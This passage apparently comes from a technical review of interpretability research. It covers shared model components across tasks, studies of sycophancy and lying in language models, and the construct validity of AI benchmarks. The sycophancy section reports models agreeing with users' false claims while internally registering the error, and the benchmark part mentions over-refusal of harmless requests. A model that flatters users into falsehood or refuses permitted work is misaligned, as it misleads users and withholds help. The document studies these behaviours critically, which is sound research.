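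Li and Subramani separated the units that two tasks share from those that only one of them uses, using a stricter set of units that appear in every item. Ablating the shared units did the most damage on every task except addition. For most tasks, ablating the units that only one task used harmed other tasks as much as that task. Addition was again the exception: ablating its exclusive units removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but only 25% on other tasks. So heads and blocks can be specific to a task, though the evidence here comes from one task in six.

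### Neurons and features

A set of neurons can be specific to a task even though it covers very little of any one prediction. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26% to 31% on average, so these neurons are far from exclusive to one task. The gap also shrinks as the sets grow, from 29.4 points with the top 10% of neurons for each item to 18.1 points with the top 30%.

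Li and Subramani report that the neuron sets for different tasks hardly overlap, with Jaccard indices of at most 0.19 except between the two science tasks. The index is misleading here because the sets differ in size. In the same Gemma model, the set for hard science questions has 173 neurons, and the set for questions about colours has 6,874. Even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, the index would be only 173/6,874, or about 0.025. The published averages imply that about a fifth of the 173 neurons are also in the set for a typical task outside science. If the sets were random and the same sizes, about 1% would be.

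Two tasks gave no useful measure of specificity. On logical expressions, most of the models scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose. On indirect objects, ablating the recurring neurons didn't lower accuracy.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. Researchers call these patterns features, and each one is a direction over many units. One might expect features to do better than neurons. Li and Subramani tested them in Gemma-2-2B.

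| Units in Gemma-2-2B | Mean reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | Over 90% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features resemble neurons on both measures, although the feature sets were about a tenth the size of the neuron sets. Most of the difference in reuse comes from addition, where features had 41% reuse and neurons had 4%. The test covers only one model. The autoencoders also miss some of the activity, up to 53% of the variance in one layer, and ablating features doesn't remove the part they miss.

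In the indirect-object task, features can recur across items without determining the answer. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the items left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each item's own top 10% of features lowered the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from item to item. That seems plausible, but each item's own set contained at least four times as many features as the recurring set, and the researchers had chosen them for their effect on that item's answer.

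### Two methods, two sets

The sets of heads and blocks that the two scoring methods found for one task overlapped less (Jaccard index 0.23) than the sets that EAP-IG found for two different tasks (0.56).

The methods tend to select different kinds of unit. For indirect objects in Gemma-2-2B, 95% of the units selected by EAP-IG were MLP blocks, while 81% of those selected by relevance patching were attention heads. The methods also measure slightly different things. Li and Subramani used relevance patching to estimate the effect of restoring a unit's original activity on the altered input, whereas EAP-IG averages over points between the two inputs. Breaking an answer and restoring one can pick out different units, as the AND and OR gate examples showed.

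An overlap figure therefore means little without a comparison that uses the same method and the same kind of unit. With EAP-IG on heads and blocks, the average index for tasks as different as addition and science questions is about 0.56, a shared fraction of about 72%, so that much overlap isn't strong evidence of a common mechanism. With relevance patching, the average index between different tasks is about 0.38, so the baseline depends on the method. The 78% that Merullo and colleagues found can't be judged against either baseline, because they used another method, another model and only attention heads. Their own comparisons with years and capitals are more useful, even though they also leave out blocks.

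Ablation can't always show which method is right. The two methods' sets of neurons had an overlap index of only 0.16, but ablating either set lowered a task's accuracy by about half its normal level beyond the drop from ablating random neurons. The model may depend on both sets, so each method could be finding a different part of what the task requires.

### Single predictions and averaged sets

Very few neurons recur in half of a task's predictions, yet the grammar tests described earlier had split-half overlaps of 63% to 95%. These results are compatible because Li and Subramani select units separately for each prediction and then check how often they recur, while split-half overlap compares two sets of units, each selected by averaging over hundreds of items.

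Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons and each prediction depends on 100 of them. A pool of 200 neurons is especially useful for the task, and each neuron in the pool has a 30% chance of taking part in any given prediction. On average, 60 of the 100 neurons come from the pool, and the other 40 are drawn at random from the remaining 9,800.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Neurons that take part in at least half of the predictions | 0 |
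| Reuse | 0% |
| Neurons that two single predictions share | About 18 of 100 |
| Share of the pool that one prediction uses | About 30% |
| Split-half overlap of the top 200 neurons, with 500 items in each half | 100% |

The last figure is so high because each neuron in the pool takes part in about 150 of the 500 predictions in each half, while each neuron outside it takes part in about two. Ranking neurons by how often they take part finds the same 200 every time, even though each prediction uses fewer than half of them.

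In *Capability Localization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of figure for GPT-J. When they reworded a factual prompt several times and located the neurons for each version, the sets overlapped by 37.3% (27.5% according to the paper's introduction). When they averaged scores over many school mathematics problems, the sets from two halves of the data overlapped by 95.7%. They conclude that a model's capabilities are located in particular neurons but single facts aren't. The example above suggests a simpler explanation, that averaging removes noise and variation between items. The two figures also come from different material, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

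The scores measure each neuron's contribution relative to zero activity rather than to an altered item, so a neuron that helps with text in general can enter every set. That may explain why two datasets about emotions in text shared 43% of their neurons, only slightly more than the roughly 40% each shared with the mathematics problems.

A stable averaged set can still be useful for comparing two tests, because it shows which neurons each test tends to use. But it can hide differences between items in the same test. Suppose half the items in test A depend on one group of 100 neurons and the other half on a separate group of 100, while test B depends only on the first group. B's set would then make up half of A's averaged set. The same overlap could also occur if every item in A used some of B's neurons. Comparing the sets for single predictions would distinguish the two cases.

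### General machinery or a shared algorithm

Li and Subramani suggest that many of the shared parts have general functions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 heads and blocks were in the EAP-IG sets for all six tasks, 14 of them MLP blocks. Such blocks may store knowledge or convert words into a form that later layers can use, which almost any task would require. Of the three shared heads, one sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in inactive heads.

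Measurements during the training of another model, OLMo-2-1B, also fit this explanation. Heads and blocks recurred most across items early in training, when the model was still close to guessing on most tasks. Evidently, units can recur even when the model has no working method for the task. Li and Subramani add that two tasks may share a head or block because it holds separate features for each.

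Merullo and colleagues explain the overlap between the name and colour tasks by a shared algorithm: find a repeated word, use it to decide between the candidates, and copy the chosen one. The repair experiment provides evidence for this that overlap and ablation can't. Forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours changed how the mover heads behaved, in the direction expected from the name task. If the shared heads were just parts that any task needs, there would be no reason to expect that particular change.

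The two explanations differ less than they seem to. Another of the three heads that all six tasks share in Llama attends to the digits in addition, to "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and to the names in sentences about indirect objects. It may well be a mover head. Mover heads copy a relevant word towards the answer, which is a step in an algorithm but also something most tasks require, and they took part in the capitals task as well. The claim that names and colours have something special in common therefore depends on the combination of steps, especially the use of inhibition to choose between candidates. GPT-2 Medium didn't use inhibition effectively on colours until the researchers intervened.

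A good test would ablate only the heads that the name and colour tasks share, leaving the MLP blocks intact. It would then measure how much performance drops on two groups of new tasks that the model normally does equally well, one that requires choosing from a list and one that doesn't. The drop should be about the same in both groups if the heads are general-purpose, and mostly confined to the list tasks if the heads carry out a particular way of choosing from a list.

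## Sycophancy and lying in language models

A language model sometimes agrees with a user's mistake even though it answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer, which researchers call *sycophancy*. If a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model agrees, it may not have represented the statement as false, or it may have done so and agreed anyway. To find out which, researchers can check whether the units that respond to falsehood when the model is simply asked whether statements are true also respond to it when users state false beliefs.

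*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, April 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the internal units behind sycophancy and lying in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It concludes that the models register the user's error and agree anyway.

### Ranking heads on two tests

In the sycophancy test, the user says "I believe the answer to" a trivia question is a particular answer, then asks "Am I correct?" The user's answer is wrong in half of the prompts and right in the rest. In the factual test, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls this test "lying", although the prompts don't tell the model to deceive anyone. Each test has 200 pairs of prompts, and the two tests use different questions, so a head can't be in both sets merely because it responds to a particular name or fact.

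The units are attention heads. For each head, Pandey averages what it writes into the residual stream after wrong answers, subtracts the average after right answers, and takes the length of the difference as the score. If a head wrote only two numbers, averaging (5, 1) after wrong answers and (2, 5) after right ones, the difference would be (3, −4) and the score √(9 + 16) = 5. Like a contrast localizer, this score measures how strongly a head responds to the difference between conditions, not how much it influences the model's output.

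Pandey keeps the top √N of a model's N heads, rounded up, so that two random sets share about one head in any model. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each set contains 15, and two random sets would share about 1.1 (15²/208). The actual sets share 13, which is a shared fraction of 87% and a Jaccard index of 0.76 (13/17). Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranges from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%.

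Pandey also ran both tests on a second collection of trivia questions in two models, which gives a ceiling for the overlap.

| Sets compared | Gemma-2-2B (15 heads kept) | Llama-3.3-70B (72 heads kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy test on both collections | 15 | 61 |
| Factual test on both collections | 14 | 57 |
| Sycophancy test and factual test | 13 | 51 |

The two tests share nearly as many heads as two versions of one test, but even unrelated tasks can share many heads. When Pandey replaced the factual test with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5. Tests of sentiment and topic gave four to seven times the overlap expected by chance. Gemma's overlap of 13 is well above the baseline of 5 in 15 (33%). The 40% overlap in Phi-4 is not far above it, and Pandey reports this baseline only for Gemma.

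Pandey added a test in seven models that instructs the model to lie. The attention heads behind instructed lying overlapped with the sycophancy heads by 74% in Qwen3-8B but by only 25% in Phi-4. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tests shared 6 of 15 heads, hardly more than in the control, which involves no judgment of correctness.

Much of the overlap between the sycophancy and factual tests arises because both compare a false claim with a true one. The user states a belief on both sides of the sycophancy comparison, so a head that makes the model defer to any user, right or wrong, would score zero. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* and suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, which seems right. The overlap is good evidence that a model marks a false claim in much the same place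 whether or not it comes from a user, but it gives little help in locating the parts that make the model agree.

### Influence on the two tests

Pandey used path patching to measure the influence of individual connections between heads, and from heads to the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on the two tests correlated at 0.993. In Phi-4, the correlations between the sycophancy, factual and instructed-lying tests ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

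Such a high correlation can depend on very few connections. If three connections had an effect of 1 on both tests and the other 272 had unrelated effects of around 0.01, the correlation would still be about 0.99. In Phi-4, connections from the shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the difference between prompts, while connections from other heads restored almost none, so a small number of connections probably account for most of the effect there too. The two tests would then share their main connections, which is still an important result, but the correlation would be weak evidence about the rest.

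Patching heads one at a time gave more mixed results. Pandey ranked heads in three models by their influence on each test when patched this way, then compared the top 15 for each test. The two sets shared 10 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3.1-8B they shared only 3, compared with 0.2 expected by chance, although the tests shared 21 of that model's top 32 heads when ranked by response.

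### Zeroing the shared heads

Pandey then set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's agreement with false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on the factual test went from 69% to 70%.

These heads clearly influence how the model responds to a mistaken user. Pandey selected them partly because they respond to false statements on the factual test, but the model does just as well on that test without them. Their response to those statements was therefore a poor guide to their effect on the model's performance. By the standards of cross-ablation, only the test with the mistaken user depends on these heads.

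Pandey interprets the heads as controlling deference rather than knowledge. The model needs them to resist a user but not to judge a statement. This could be true if the model decides elsewhere whether a claim is false and these heads pass the result on when a user asks for confirmation. The two tests would then share a variable, even though only one needs these heads to use it. Alternatively, other heads may take over on the factual test when these are missing. One could test the first explanation by inserting the falsehood signal from a factual prompt while a user states a true belief, then checking whether the model starts to disagree. Researchers made the same kind of swap between grammatical constructions.

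The results from other models complicate Pandey's reading. In Qwen2.5-32B, factual accuracy again hardly changed, from 68.5% to 67.5%. In Qwen3-8B it stayed at 50%, which is chance on a balanced true-or-false test, so there was no accuracy to lose. Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 points from 100%. If the heads only signalled that the user was wrong, removing them should not have made the model disagree more. Pandey suggests that the sign of the effect depends on how inclined a model already is to agree, but a starting rate of 100% explains only why agreement couldn't rise, not why it fell so far.

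Pandey estimated which answer the model favoured at each layer by converting the layer's activity into word probabilities as if it were the last layer. Pandey then compared these estimates between prompts on which the model corrected the user and prompts on which it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the last layer. Pandey takes the fall as a sign that late layers override an earlier correct judgment, but the gap doesn't show which answer the model favoured in the middle layers when it went on to agree. If the model had registered the user's error equally in both groups and overridden it in one, the gap should have started small and grown in later layers.

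### Larger models and further training

At 70 billion parameters, the shared heads are no longer necessary for sycophancy. Pandey set the 57 shared heads of Llama-3.1-70B to their average activity, and sycophancy changed by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to 17. Doing the same to random heads had about the same effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, the change was 3 points. Pandey attributes the small effect to redundancy, since 57 heads are only 1.1% of the model's total and others may serve the same function.

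Patching the heads still has some effect. Replacing their activity with their activity from prompts with a correct opinion restored about 13% of the difference between prompts in both models, while patching random heads restored almost nothing. Pandey calls the heads sufficient on this basis, which overstates a 13% effect. Removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream had a larger effect, raising sycophancy by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and 27 in Llama-3.3-70B. But this doesn't show that the shared heads are responsible, because many other parts of the model also write along that direction.

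Llama-3.3-70B is Llama-3.1-70B with different training after the initial stage. Its sycophancy rate is 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older version, yet the number of heads shared by the two tests only fell from 57 to 51 out of 72. When Pandey trained Mistral-7B to correct mistaken users, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2%, but a classifier trained to recognize users' errors still recognized false statements in the factual test about as well as before. A model's score on one test can therefore change a lot while the signal that test shares with another remains.

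### Opinions: the same heads, another direction

Pandey's most important result for comparing tests comes from a test that contrasts agreement with disagreement on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where neither answer is true or false. Pandey ranked the heads again and counted those in the top set for all three tests: sycophancy, factual judgment and opinion.

| Model | Heads kept for each test | Heads in all three sets |
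|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72 | 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 29 |

Chance would give less than a tenth of a head in each case. Pandey then compared the directions for the tests, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (sum of the products of matching weights) / (length of one direction × length of the other)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The directions the top heads wrote for sycophancy and for factual judgment had an average cosine of 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model. The cosine between the opinion direction and either of the others was below 0.14 in absolute value. The opinion test therefore uses many of the same heads, but they write a direction nearly at right angles to the other two.

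Three details weaken the comparison. Directions computed from shuffled labels can have a cosine of 0.3 to 0.5 by chance, so the alignment between sycophancy and factual judgment is not always far above chance. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.44, while 5% of shuffled comparisons reached 0.38. The opinion test also contrasts agreement with disagreement, while the other two contrast false claims with true ones, and that difference alone could produce a different direction. Finally, zeroing the heads common to all three tests reduced agreement on the opinion test by only 2 points in Gemma-2-2B and 6.5 in Llama-3.3-70B, so these heads respond to opinions but do little to determine the answer.

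Researchers also disagree about whether sycophancy and factual judgment share a direction. Pandey's classifiers, trained on sycophancy prompts, ranked a random false statement above a random true one 83% to 85% of the time in three models and 61% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B (guessing gives 50%). Ying and colleagues had earlier reported figures of about 60% for classifiers trained on truth and tested on sycophancy. Pandey attributes the discrepancy to ordinary classifiers picking up details specific to one test, whereas a simple difference between averages keeps only what the tests share. This explanation doesn't seem to work, because the paper's appendix describes the classifiers behind its own higher figures as ordinary ones too.

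In Mistral-7B, removing the factual direction lowered sycophancy by 14%, but removing the sycophancy direction did not impair the model's ability to separate true statements from false ones. These results are a further hint that the two directions are loosely linked.

### Two variables in two units

This case fits the earlier example of two tests that depend on a + b and a − b, where a and b are the activities of two units. Suppose the model uses a + b to represent how false a statement is, and a − b to represent how much it agrees with an opinion.

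| Input | a | b | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| True statement | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Opinion it agrees with | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Opinion it disagrees with | 2 | 5 | 7 | −3 |

The falsehood contrast changes the two units by (3, 3), and the opinion contrast changes them by (3, −3). Each unit changes by 3 in absolute value in both tests, so a score that ignores sign, like Pandey's, ranks the units equally, and the shared fraction is 100%. But the cosine between the two contrasts' changes is (3 × 3 − 3 × 3)/(√18 × √18) = 0.

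Interventions can change either variable alone. Starting from the opinion the model agrees with:

| Intervention | a | b | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Add 1 to both units | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Add 1 to a, subtract 1 from b | 6 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Set a to zero | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Adding 1 to both units makes the statement look more false without changing agreement. Moving the units in opposite directions changes agreement without making the statement look more or less false. Zeroing either unit changes both variables, as with the neuron that carried both grammatical number and formality. The pattern classifiers for pain and rejection in brain imaging avoided confusing shared units with a shared variable because they compared directions over voxels. This confusion is even easier with attention heads, since each head outputs a long list of numbers and can hold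 many directions by itself.

### More variables than units

Two units can also carry more than two variables if some interference between the variables is acceptable. Researchers call this *superposition*. For three variables, the directions could point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the first variable is 2 and the others are 0, the activities are (2, 0). The weighted sums along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and a network that sets negative values to zero recovers all three variables exactly. If the first two variables are both 2 and the third is 0, the activities are (1, 1.73) and the sums are 1, 1 and −2, so the network recovers the first two variables at half their value. The arrangement works well only when the variables are rarely active together.

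A space with a thousand dimensions has only a thousand directions exactly at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If a language model uses many of these directions to represent variables, most units help represent many variables, and two tests can easily involve the same unit while measuring different variables.

The choice of units is also partly arbitrary. Later parts of a model take weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. One could replace those numbers with an equally long list of weighted sums, adjust the weights that write to and read from the stream, and get the same answers (apart from details of how some models rescale their activity). In the example above, units that carried a + b and a − b would work as well as units that carried a and b, but the two tests would then share no units. This applies directly to the residual-stream positions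 that Kryvosheieva and colleagues counted for grammar tests. Neurons and attention heads are less arbitrary, because each neuron applies its activation function to its own input and each head has its own attention pattern, but a variable can still be spread over several of them.

Sparse autoencoder features are an attempt to find better units, since each feature is a direction. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey's sycophancy and factual tests shared 13 of 15 heads but only 24 of their top 100 features in one layer and 31 in another. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they shared 41. But a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative shared 24 features with the sycophancy test and 32 with the factual one, so part of the overlap may be a general signal for a favourable or unfavourable verdict. Pandey argues that the shared features rule out superposition as an explanation for the shared heads. The overlap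 does make coincidence unlikely, but most of the top features for the two tests are different.

### Agreement and praise as separate directions

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared directions rather than heads. They studied three behaviours, using only questions that the model answered correctly without a user's suggestion:

- sycophantic agreement, such as repeating a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5
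- genuine agreement, which means repeating a user's true claim
- sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant"

The direction for each behaviour is the model's average activity when the behaviour was present minus its average when the behaviour was absent. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each of the other two stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

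The researchers then added or subtracted each direction while the model ran. The table gives changes in percentage points for Qwen3-30B, averaged over layers.

| Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement (added) | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement (subtracted) | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Sycophantic praise (added) | 9.3 | 0.4 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours are functionally separate. The evidence is good for praise but weaker than it looks for the two kinds of agreement, because the model started out agreeing with every true claim and almost no false ones. A single, general direction for agreement would therefore produce much the same table. Adding it would raise agreement with false claims and leave agreement with true claims at its maximum. Subtracting it would lower agreement with true claims and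 leave agreement with false claims near zero.

The change in cosine doesn't require two kinds of agreement either. Suppose a model has one signal for agreement, of strength a, and an independent signal for falsehood, of strength b. Sycophantic agreement combines agreement with falsehood, so its direction is the sum of the two signals. Genuine agreement combines agreement with truth, so its direction is their difference. The cosine between them is

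(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

The cosine is 0.99 when b is 7% of a, and falls to 0.07 when b grows to 93% of a. A general agreement signal, joined in later layers by a signal for falsehood, would therefore produce the observed pattern. Two orthogonal directions can be built from the same two variables, and the same units can represent two different variables.

A harder test, using questions about common misconceptions, removes most of the problem with the starting point, because Qwen3-30B agreed with false information in 49.8% of its answers before any intervention. Using the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other, and using the direction for genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other. This is better evidence that one kind of agreement can change without the other. But the model could still be combining an agreement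 signal with a truth signal, since changing both together could have the same effect.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Pandey asks whether a user's error and a false statement activate the same signal, and Vennemeyer and colleagues ask whether agreeing with a false claim looks different inside the model from agreeing with a true one. If a signal for falsehood were active in both settings, the answer to both questions would be yes. But Vennemeyer and colleagues treat orthogonal directions as evidence of separate mechanisms, while Pandey treats them as different content carried by the same heads. Neither study tests whether the same heads produce both praise and agreement, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to dishonesty.

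### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Chen and colleagues looked for the heads that Pandey's contrast would miss. They used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong after the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)". They patched each head's output from the prompt without the opinion into the prompt with it, and measured how much this restored the right answer.

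Some heads could matter here only because they retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. A third prompt, used to identify these heads, contained no opinion and swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The model's answer then changed from D to B because the correct letter had changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both comparisons, while a group of earlier heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Ablating a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on prompts without an opinion nearly unchanged. In two other models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

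Zeroing Pandey's heads in Gemma-2-2B made the model more sycophantic, while ablating the heads found by contrasting an opinion with no opinion makes models less so. These results are compatible because the two sets of heads do different things. Pandey's heads, found by contrasting wrong opinions with right ones, help the model resist a mistake, while the other set brings the opinion into the model's answer. Both sets come from tests of "sycophancy", so the name doesn't show that they have opposite effects.

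Chen and colleagues repeated the search with other kinds of prompt and compared the ten most important early heads in each case with the original ten. By chance, each new set would share about 0.2 heads with the original on average.

| Change to the prompt | Heads in common | Correlation over all early heads |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers instead of letters | 8 | 0.85 |
| Opinion stated after the model has answered | 8 | 0.73 |
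| Answer described without using its words | 8 | 0.86 |
| "Are you sure?" with no answer suggested | 4 | 0.27 |

When the user only expresses doubt, several of the heads involved encode the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. This may explain another disagreement. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found that influential heads attend to a user's expressions of doubt. According to Pandey, it also found limited overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth. Pandey attributes this to differences in prompt format, but the model may just process doubt differently from a stated opinion.

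*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) also argues for several mechanisms. It proposes three modes of sycophancy and studies them in 948 situations. A classifier given only the text of the model's answers identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Perfect separation is weak evidence unless it holds on new situations, because a classifier with thousands of activity values per example can divide 948 examples into almost any groups.

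### Deference to users and to other sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question the assumption in all these studies that the user matters. They suggest that agreeing with a mistaken user is one case of a broader and mostly useful process, in which a model revises its answer when given new information in its context. In their experiments, four recent commercial models followed a false claim more often when it came from a credible source, such as a professor or a textbook, than when it came from the user. Whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer also made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that models agree mainly to win the user's approval.

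Shapira and colleagues compared the two processes inside a model using individual weights as units. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal should reduce sycophancy without harming other abilities. Setting them to zero lowered the rate at which the model gave in to a user from 57.4% to 37.5%, while removing random weights of similar size left it at 57.4%. Removing the 1,000 weights also made the model less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, even when they were right and it was wrong. Its performance on other tasks, including learning from examples in the prompt, hardly changed.

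They then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two tests therefore depend on a substantial number of the same weights, but their overlap is less than half of that between two runs of the sycophancy test. Removing the sycophancy weights did not consistently reduce flattering feedback or excessive validation of users, which fits the view that agreement and praise are separate.

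If this account is right, the early heads that Chen and colleagues found may carry any answer the prompt suggests, no matter who it is attributed to. The study's prompts always attribute the answer to the user. Replacing "I believe" with "A textbook says" and patching the same heads would show whether they specifically carry a user's opinion.

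## Personality questionnaires and correlated test scores

The comparisons so far have all required access to a network's internals. Psychologists seldom have that kind of access to the people they study, so they give two tests to many people and correlate the scores. People who evaluate AI models have started to do the same with models, and the method works even on commercial models whose internals outsiders can't see.

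*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains the reasoning with two collections of mathematics problems, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should score above average on the other, which psychologists call *convergent validity*. The two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with a geography test, which is called *discriminant validity*. If MATH correlates as strongly with geography as with FrontierMath, the scores are no evidence of a mathematical skill separate from a general ability to do well on tests.

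Developers of AI benchmarks often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities. To compare results, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

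### The latent factor model

The simplest mathematical form of this reasoning is the *latent factor model*:

score = loading × factor + error

The factor is something nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical skill. The loading is how strongly test scores depend on the factor. The error covers everything else that affects the scores, such as badly worded questions and skills that only this test requires.

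Suppose we scale all scores and factors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an algebra test has a loading of 0.8 on a skill and a geometry test has a loading of 0.7 on the same skill, a student with a skill of 1.5 will score 1.2 on algebra and 1.05 on geometry, plus an error on each test. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the tests over many students is the product of the loadings, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

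If a history test has a loading of 0.9 on a different factor, historical knowledge, and the two factors correlate at 0.3, then the algebra and history scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.22. Researchers work in the opposite direction, from the correlations to the factors and loadings that would best explain them.

### When the test-takers are AI models

A psychologist can test thousands of unrelated people, but there are fewer AI models, and many are closely related, such as a large and a small version of one model. Five versions that score almost alike provide little more evidence than one. Kearns points out that companies may also release only the models that do well in their own tests. The models in use change quickly too, so a pattern in this year's models may not hold for next year's.

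The most serious problem is that models tend to be better or worse at everything together. Suppose test A has a correlation of 0.8 with model size and test B a correlation of 0.7, and that they have nothing else in common. They will correlate at 0.56, exactly like algebra and geometry in the example above. To see what remains once size is out of the picture, researchers can use a partial correlation:

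partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AS × r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_BS²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between the tests, and r_AS and r_BS are their correlations with size. In this case the result is zero. If the tests had correlated at 0.70, the result would be 0.14/0.43, or about 0.33, which would suggest that they share something besides size.

Kearns made a similar correction for 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. He predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, then correlated the prediction errors between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect general quality, because better training data can also raise many scores at once, and correcting for the number of parameters doesn't account for training data.

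### Fifty-six benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They sorted the benchmarks by concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they correlated the models' rankings on the other 48. To account for similarities between related models, they resampled whole families when estimating uncertainty.

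Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so they had convergent but not discriminant validity. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for general ability, so this result doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. Safety benchmarks often lacked convergent validity, because two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusal, correlated weakly and sometimes negatively. A model's score on one was then a poor guide to its score on the other.

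The way a benchmark is scored also mattered, sometimes more than the concept it tests. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal correlate. Sharing a score format (such as multiple choice) had a coefficient of 0.275, and sharing a concept had a coefficient of 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by another language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. Comparisons of units have a similar weakness, since they also depend on the scoring method.

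The BBQ benchmark seems to be mislabelled as a test of bias. Models read about an ambiguous situation, for example that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and have to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it relies on stereotypes or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

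The results for refusal are harder to interpret. Some benchmarks reward models for refusing harmful requests, and others reward them for not refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, and found that assuming two separate abilities helped more for this pair than for any other pair of concepts.

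But a single variable, the inclination to refuse, could explain the negative correlation by raising one score and lowering the other. The statistical model of one shared ability can't represent this, because it assumes that more of the ability helps on every question. The researchers describe reversing the scores of two other groups of benchmarks to get around this limit, but not the scores for refusing harmless requests. Reversing those scores too would show whether one variable is enough.

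### Economic benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments or tasks on a computer's command line. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether these benchmarks measure anything that others don't. The data came from a public leaderboard that listed 421 model configurations in July 2026, many of them the same model at different levels of reasoning effort. Only 96 configurations, from 89 distinct models, had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, four of which imitate paid work.

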